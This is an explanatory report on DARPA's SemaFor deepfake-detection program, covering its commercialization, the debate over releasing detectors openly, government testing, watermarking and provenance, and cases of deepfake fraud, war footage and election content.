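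In March 2025 DARPA said it was "actively transitioning" the technologies to the US government, but it did not name any agency or tool. An intelligence agency would have good reason to keep quiet about which detectors it uses, so the tools may have been used despite the lack of public evidence. Without that evidence, outsiders cannot tell how much the government got for its money.

### Aptima and the commercial market

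DARPA also wanted companies to sell the technology. Its Commercial Strategy Office, which dates from 2019, tries to bring DARPA-funded research to market faster and to attract private US investment, according to DARPA's *Commercial Strategy Office*. The office's contract with Aptima became public in May 2025. Aptima (2025) described itself as SemaFor's lead for testing and evaluation, a role DARPA had given to PAR Government Systems when it announced the teams in 2021. Aptima may have taken over the role later.

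Aptima said its task was to "explore commercial pathways" that could turn the research into products. According to Biometric Update's *DARPA taps Aptima to bring media forensics to market amid deepfake surge*, Aptima was to identify markets, develop prototypes that work outside military settings, and plan how to approach government, civil society and private companies. The article also mentions browser extensions and connections to YouTube and TikTok, but these are the writer's own suggestions, and it names no actual product or customer.

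The best-documented work by Aptima's staff since then is on the SAFE contests, where they helped organize tests of speech and video detectors. This research is useful and draws on the company's experience as an evaluator, but it does not show that anyone has bought a SemaFor tool.

### The argument over open release

Turek explained the strategy at CSIS in March 2024, two weeks after the catalog was announced. He said that falsified media threatens insurance companies, online commerce and the scientific process as well as the government, and that the government cannot be the only one paying for defenses. He wanted a commercial industry to take over much of the work. The open-source tools were meant to be "reference implementations," working examples that companies could use to build their own products.

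He also thought selling to the public could be the most efficient way to supply the Pentagon. Military users need someone to maintain software after a research program ends, and the money for that is often hard to find. A company with other customers can maintain the software as part of its business and sell the same product to the Defense Department.

The main objection is that forgers can read published code too. Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya (2021) argue in *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma* that the more accessible a detector becomes, the more easily people can get around it. They developed the argument in workshops with ten specialists from news organizations, technology companies, machine-learning research and human rights work. A detector that anyone can use is much more exposed than one kept private by a few experts who examine recordings that could affect millions of lives. Leibowicz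 and colleagues point out that fraud prevention has often depended on a period of secrecy, although some researchers believe that publishing a system's weaknesses always makes it stronger in the end.

Leibowicz and colleagues found no single best policy for sharing detectors, because the right amount of openness depends on who will use the detector and which forgers it has to stop. They did not conclude that detectors should stay secret. Journalists, fact-checkers and human rights groups need them, and few of these organizations can build their own.

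Turek's plan partly answers the objection, because a company can start from a published example, train it on newer material and keep the resulting detector private. The SAFE contests are also only partly open. The organizers published the scores but kept the test data hidden, and entrants did not have to reveal their code. The catalog's age also limits the harm, since a forger with a current generator can learn little from a detector built for the GANs of 2020. But such a detector is of equally little use to a newsroom.

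In practice, upkeep has been the bigger problem. Detectors need retraining as generators change, though perhaps less often than feared. One team in the SAFE video contest trained on a single generator and still reached an AUC of 0.88 across all 13. But its AUC was 0.99 for some generators and 0.62 for two others, and without new tests, users would not know which generators' videos the detector was missing. Testing and retraining cost money, which a free catalog does not bring in, while a company with paying customers has both the funds and the incentive to do them. The catalog's history since 2024 therefore supports Turek's case for a commercial market better than it supports open release on its own.

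### Who tests detectors for the government now

The standards institute NIST has the longest record in this work. According to NIST (2021), it defined the tasks and measures for MediFor and managed the technical evaluations from 2017 to 2020. It then continued with the Open Media Forensics Challenge, which is separate from AI FORCE. Slides from January describe recurring evaluations that include deepfake detection and allow year-to-year comparisons (NIST, 2025). One aim is to help detectors move from the laboratory into field use.

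The Department of Homeland Security tests deepfake detection for the more specific purpose of checking people's identities. In October 2026 it gave details of the benchmarks for its RIVR-2 trials, as Singal reports in *DHS puts numbers behind RIVR-2, details new deepfake testing* (2026). The trials also cover identity verification, selfie matching, and detecting tricks such as holding a photograph or mask up to the camera. For the next round, RIVR-3, the department plans harder test data, recurring tests and results published by name.

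## What Turek and Corvey said about the risks of deepfakes

Doermann gave the leaders' starkest warning. In June 2019, he testified to Congress that a mass of fabricated evidence for an invented event could lead to social unrest or retaliation before anyone countered it. He thought this was "not very far in the future." WBUR's *Reality wars*, a radio program on deepfakes and national security, replayed a clip of the testimony in June 2023.

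When DARPA named SemaFor's teams in March 2021, it warned that wholly invented news stories with matching photos and video might not be far off. Turek was calmer in his own remarks, which focused on how hard it still was for a generator to get every detail of meaning right.

Later that year he told a conference on identity that technical solutions "don't solve the entirety of the problem," GovCIO reported. He compared SemaFor's tools to a spam filter and said they might recognize falsified media and help the government understand and deter an adversary's disinformation campaigns. But he said the country also needed new policies and a public that looked at media "with appropriate skepticism." The comparison works well for sorting large collections, where a filter can be useful despite its mistakes. Because wrongly dismissing real footage of an atrocity does more damage than losing an email,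 the comparison is less reassuring for a single important recording.

Too much skepticism is also a danger. Hany Farid, a digital forensics researcher then at the University of California, Berkeley, said on the WBUR program that a politician caught on a genuine recording can now claim it is fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call this advantage the liar's dividend. It grows as people learn how good deepfakes have become, so public warnings about deepfakes can increase it.

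### Old forgeries and new forgers

In a 2024 workshop paper, Christodorescu, Turek and colleagues place deepfakes in a longer history of forged pictures. They reproduce a picture of General Ulysses S. Grant that someone assembled around 1902 from three Civil War photographs: one of Grant, one of another general and one of a group of prisoners. They also mention Stalin's retouchers and the young photographers who fooled part of the public with cardboard fairies. People forged pictures for money, attention and political power long before they had AI. AI reduces the skill and resources needed to make a convincing forgery, so more people can attempt one and they can produce many more.

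A chart from the MediFor program helps researchers think about who these people might be. The horizontal axis shows types of adversary in order of increasing capability, and the vertical axis shows the resources available to them. An amateur with a phone would belong near the lower left, and a well-funded intelligence service near the upper right. Each forgery technique requires some minimum of skill and resources. When a new AI tool makes a technique cheaper and easier, the technique moves toward the lower left, and more adversaries can use it.

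Christodorescu and colleagues suggest using the chart to anticipate which attacks might come from which adversaries, and to decide where defenses such as watermarks are worth putting in place beforehand. They call the chart "notional." It is based on judgment rather than measurements, and they ask for research to quantify it, such as economic models of the threats. The chart also covers only what adversaries can do, and an intelligence service that could fake a president's speech may not choose to if it has easier ways to get what it wants.

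The paper lists attacks that people had predicted. The filmmaker Jordan Peele had shown a fake Barack Obama in a public service announcement. A writer had coined "ransomfake" for a scheme in which a criminal fabricates a compromising video of someone and demands payment to keep it private. Christodorescu and colleagues report that many attacks of these general kinds had occurred by 2023, but their examples are deepfakes of presidents Zelenskyy and Putin during the Russia-Ukraine war and fabricated historical events, not extortion.

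The Zelenskyy video, from March 2022, lasted about a minute and showed him telling Ukrainian soldiers to lay down their arms. It spread widely on social media, but Ukraine's army kept fighting. The paper also describes a fraud from November 2023, aimed mainly at South Africans. A fake news clip showed Elon Musk and two presenters from South Africa's public broadcaster. After one presenter gave a brief introduction, Musk promoted investment software. The broadcaster and both presenters denounced it.

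### Why source and intent might matter more than detection

Corvey told WBUR in June 2023 that synthesized media had once been an outlier, but that AI models might soon have at least retouched most media on the internet. He said SemaFor's task was therefore becoming "much more of a characterization problem." He gave the example of an AI-generated picture of a squirrel riding a skateboard in Central Park, which an artist then edits in Photoshop. The picture is harmless, but a propagandist could use the same techniques. Corvey expected SemaFor's software to flag possibly harmful items for human moderators, and social media companies or regulators to decide what to do about them.

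On DARPA's podcast the same month, Corvey said he expected the wide public discussion of AI to result in a "socially responsible application" of the tools for analyzing deepfakes. In March 2024 he and Turek joined specialists from Google, LinkedIn and the network-analysis company Graphika on a panel at the South by Southwest festival. According to DARPA's *SXSW Panel Replay* (2024), the panel was about how analytical tools, including SemaFor's, can help organizations and individuals protect themselves.

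Turek made the argument most fully at CSIS later that month. When the interviewer, Gregory Allen, asked whether authentication would stay ahead of forgery, Turek would not predict the outcome. He expected people to use generators "at speed and scale," perhaps for disinformation or for phishing messages tailored to each victim, and said criminals had already used them for financial fraud. He then explained why SemaFor was not designed around detection alone.

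He reasons that if generative AI becomes ubiquitous, advertisers, artists and ordinary users would produce synthetic media all the time, mostly for harmless reasons. Knowing that an item is synthetic would then no longer help much in judging whether it is dangerous. But it would still help to know which organization or software the item came from, and whether that matches the claimed source. It would also help to assess why someone made the item and how they presented it.

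As synthetic media becomes more common, even a perfect detector could become nearly useless for finding malicious items. Suppose that 1 in every 1,000 items online is malicious, that all the malicious items are synthetic, and that the detector makes no mistakes. If 2 percent of all items are synthetic, then 5 percent of the items it flags are malicious, which makes them worth checking. If 80 percent are synthetic, only about 0.1 percent of the flagged items are malicious, hardly more than in a random sample.

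An incident from spring 2023 shows the value of knowing the source. Bill Browder, a prominent critic of the Russian government, joined a video call with someone who looked like Petro Poroshenko, the former president of Ukraine. The man suggested easing sanctions on Russian oligarchs in return for money, and ended by playing a rap song while Browder and his colleagues stood with their hands on their hearts. Browder's staff confirmed the deception by tracing the invitation to a recently created Russian internet domain, even though that evidence could not show how the impostor had produced Poroshenko's face.

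The forecast is weaker where no synthetic media should appear at all. A court needs to know whether a recording offered as evidence is genuine, a bank whether it is looking at a live customer, and parents whether a desperate call in their child's voice is really from their child. The spread of harmless AI art elsewhere does not make detection less useful in these cases. Turek's argument applies best to social media feeds and other large mixed collections, which SemaFor's analysts were also supposed to sort.

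### What this implies for provenance records and watermarks

Recording the source of media when someone creates it is easier than inferring the source later. On the WBUR program, Farid recommended recording it at creation and cited the Content Authenticity Initiative, a project to sign and watermark both real and synthetic media when it is created. A provenance record is a signed statement of where a file came from. If someone copies a picture without that record, a watermark can still survive because it is a signal inside the content itself.

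Christodorescu and colleagues describe a watermarking method as an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes the generative model and the user's prompt, usually along with a secret key, and produces marked content. It can also embed a short message. The decoder returns 1 if it finds the watermark in a piece of content and 0 if it does not. In some schemes the encoder and decoder share a secret key, so only people with the key can check for the mark. In others, anyone can check with a public key.

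A watermark that indicates only that AI made a picture gives information that Turek expected to become less valuable. If the optional message identifies the software or account behind the picture, the watermark would help with attribution. According to Christodorescu and colleagues, attribution matters especially to the US government, because its legal authority to respond can depend on who is behind the falsified media.

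Watermarks are also fairly easy to lose. JPEG compression can remove older kinds of image watermarks, and paraphrasing can remove text watermarks. Newer image watermarks that use neural networks can withstand ordinary processing because developers include such processing in the training. But adding random noise to the image and having a diffusion model clean it up can produce nearly the same image without the watermark. Christodorescu and colleagues cite a theoretical result that this works against watermarks that alter the image only slightly, as invisible ones do. Forgers can also use an openly available model that adds no watermark.

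Provenance is therefore more useful for confirming honest sources than for identifying fakes. If a news agency signs its photographs, readers can confirm that a picture came from the agency. A missing signature is weak evidence that a picture is fake as long as most genuine photographs are also unsigned.

Neither method reveals intent. A signed, unaltered photograph of one riot can appear with a caption that places it in another city. Turek admitted at CSIS that malicious purpose was very hard to define. Corvey's division of labor, in which the software flags items and a company decides which ones to take down, does not remove that difficulty, because the company still needs a definition of malice and the software needs to have learned something close to it.

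### Farid's change of view

Farid's later statements are relevant to how long detectors remain useful. *Detecting Deep-Fake Videos from Appearance and Behavior* (2020) acknowledges DARPA's funding of his group, but the contract number suggests that the award dates from 2016, the year MediFor's research began. Berkeley led one of SemaFor's teams, though DARPA's announcement named no individual researchers. Farid's research clearly contributed to the person-of-interest models that the two programs developed, but whether he worked on SemaFor is not established.

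In June 2023 Corvey and Farid gave WBUR different accounts of how well detectors could keep up with forgers. Corvey said that many of the best generators resembled an earlier model in design, so a detector trained on the old model could often catch the new one. He pointed to the StyleGAN3 experiment and argued that releasing a detector alongside the generator made it "much less likely" that anyone could use that generator for harm. Farid said that a new defense usually lasted 6 to 12 months, that he could start work only after the adversary had released a new tool, and that nobody could analyze the billions of items people upload every day.

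By July 2026 Farid was more pessimistic. WBUR's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026) reports that he no longer trusts his own eyes to verify images or video. Iowa Public Radio's 2026 summary of the broadcast, published under the same title, adds that deepfakes are now good enough to evade tools he created.

This counts against Corvey's hope that defenders could keep pace by building on a generator's predecessors, at least as a lasting solution. It also weakens Turek's 2021 point about errors of meaning, since a trained observer would catch such errors. But it does not show that all detection fails. In the Scientific American interview *A deepfake can ruin you before breakfast*, Farid says his company, GetReal, looks for traces that many generators share and that remain after a file is compressed or resized.

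Farid expects detection to become reliable on live calls sooner than in files. An impostor on a call has to produce the fake instantly, while someone forging a file can work on it all day. Detection software on a call can also wait five seconds and examine hundreds of frames. Farid has a commercial interest in people worrying about deepfakes, but he also admits that fakes get past his own tools, which seems unlikely to help him sell new ones.

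### Fraud and sexual abuse

Later accounts support Turek's warnings about fraud and phishing. Farid told Scientific American that generative AI was "supercharging" voice scams against grandparents and chief executives, and that impostors had begun joining Zoom and Teams meetings. An impostor also imitated Farid's voice in a call to a lawyer working with him on a sensitive case. The call appeared to come from Farid's number, and the caller discussed the case. The lawyer grew suspicious and called Farid back, and the two agreed on a code word for the rest of the case. These individual accounts show that the attacks happen, but not how much money people lose to them.

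The lawyer's defense was to call back, which required no detector. Calling back checks the source, in line with Turek's forecast, and works however good the imitation is. It also supports his 2021 remark that technical tools are only part of the answer.

Turek's examples at CSIS did not include sexual images made without the subject's consent, one of the most serious harms and the one Farid puts first among current harms. SemaFor's approach offers victims little, because a fake can humiliate someone even when every viewer knows it is fake, and its malicious purpose is usually obvious. Platforms can block known images by matching their digital fingerprints, which works fairly well for recordings of real child abuse because the same files circulate repeatedly. But Farid notes that an abuser using AI can make 100 new images in 30 seconds. He would rather hold companies liable and go after the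 services that host the tools, list them in app stores or process payments for them.

### War

Within minutes of Israel's strike on Evin Prison in Tehran in June 2025, a grainy black-and-white video of an explosion at the entrance was circulating on X. Experts told CBS News that AI may have produced it, because the sign above the door was wrong and the explosion looked inconsistent. Turek had built SemaFor to find these kinds of errors, and they were still appearing four years after he described them.

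The video also shows why a verdict of "synthetic" can mislead. The strike was real, so anyone who took the fake video as evidence that the prison had not been hit would have been wrong. Researchers at Clemson University found that a coordinated network of accounts amplified some of the content circulating at the time, apparently to undermine confidence in the Iranian government. That finding about source and purpose explains more about the campaign than a detector's score could.

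A 2026 case raised the opposite problem of proving that something did happen. CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* reported that in February a Tomahawk cruise missile hit an Iranian elementary school and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. President Trump suggested that the missile might have been somebody else's, and Iran released video as evidence that it was American. Investigators need to determine whether such a video is fabricated, but even a genuine video of a Tomahawk might not prove who fired it.

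The same article gives Farid's estimate that half of the widely viewed content on the internet is fake. This is one expert's judgment, and "fake" is a stronger word than Corvey's "retouched." If the estimate is even roughly right, the condition on which Turek based his forecast is nearly met.

### Elections and the case that the danger is overstated

Some researchers think the political danger has been exaggerated. Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023) that false stories were already plentiful and most people paid them little attention, so a larger supply would change little. Forgers could already make convincing pictures with Photoshop. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reached a similar conclusion in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), which examined known uses of AI in elections that year. They found no intent to deceive in half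 of the cases, and judged that people could have made the deceptive content cheaply without AI.

These arguments apply to the leaders' warnings about disinformation at scale, and to DARPA's statement in March 2024 that the speed and breadth of such campaigns require automated defenses. They do not apply to the warnings about fraud, which needs only one victim to succeed. The history in Turek's workshop paper also gives the skeptics some support, since people were fooled by cardboard fairies, which suggests that the quality of the forgery was never the main constraint. However, a count of known election deepfakes cannot include those that nobody noticed, and it does not measure the liar's dividend. The 2024 cases also predate the generators that defeated Farid's tools.

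A poor fake can do damage if it spreads quickly enough. In May 2023 a verified Twitter account that looked like it belonged to Bloomberg News posted an AI-generated image of an explosion at the Pentagon, and the Russian state outlet RT shared it. Farid told WBUR that the image was not very good, but that the US stock market lost half a trillion dollars in two minutes and recovered only after people debunked it. He thought automated trading almost certainly played some part. Checking who owned the account would have exposed the deception as surely as analyzing the image, if someone had done it before the traders reacted.
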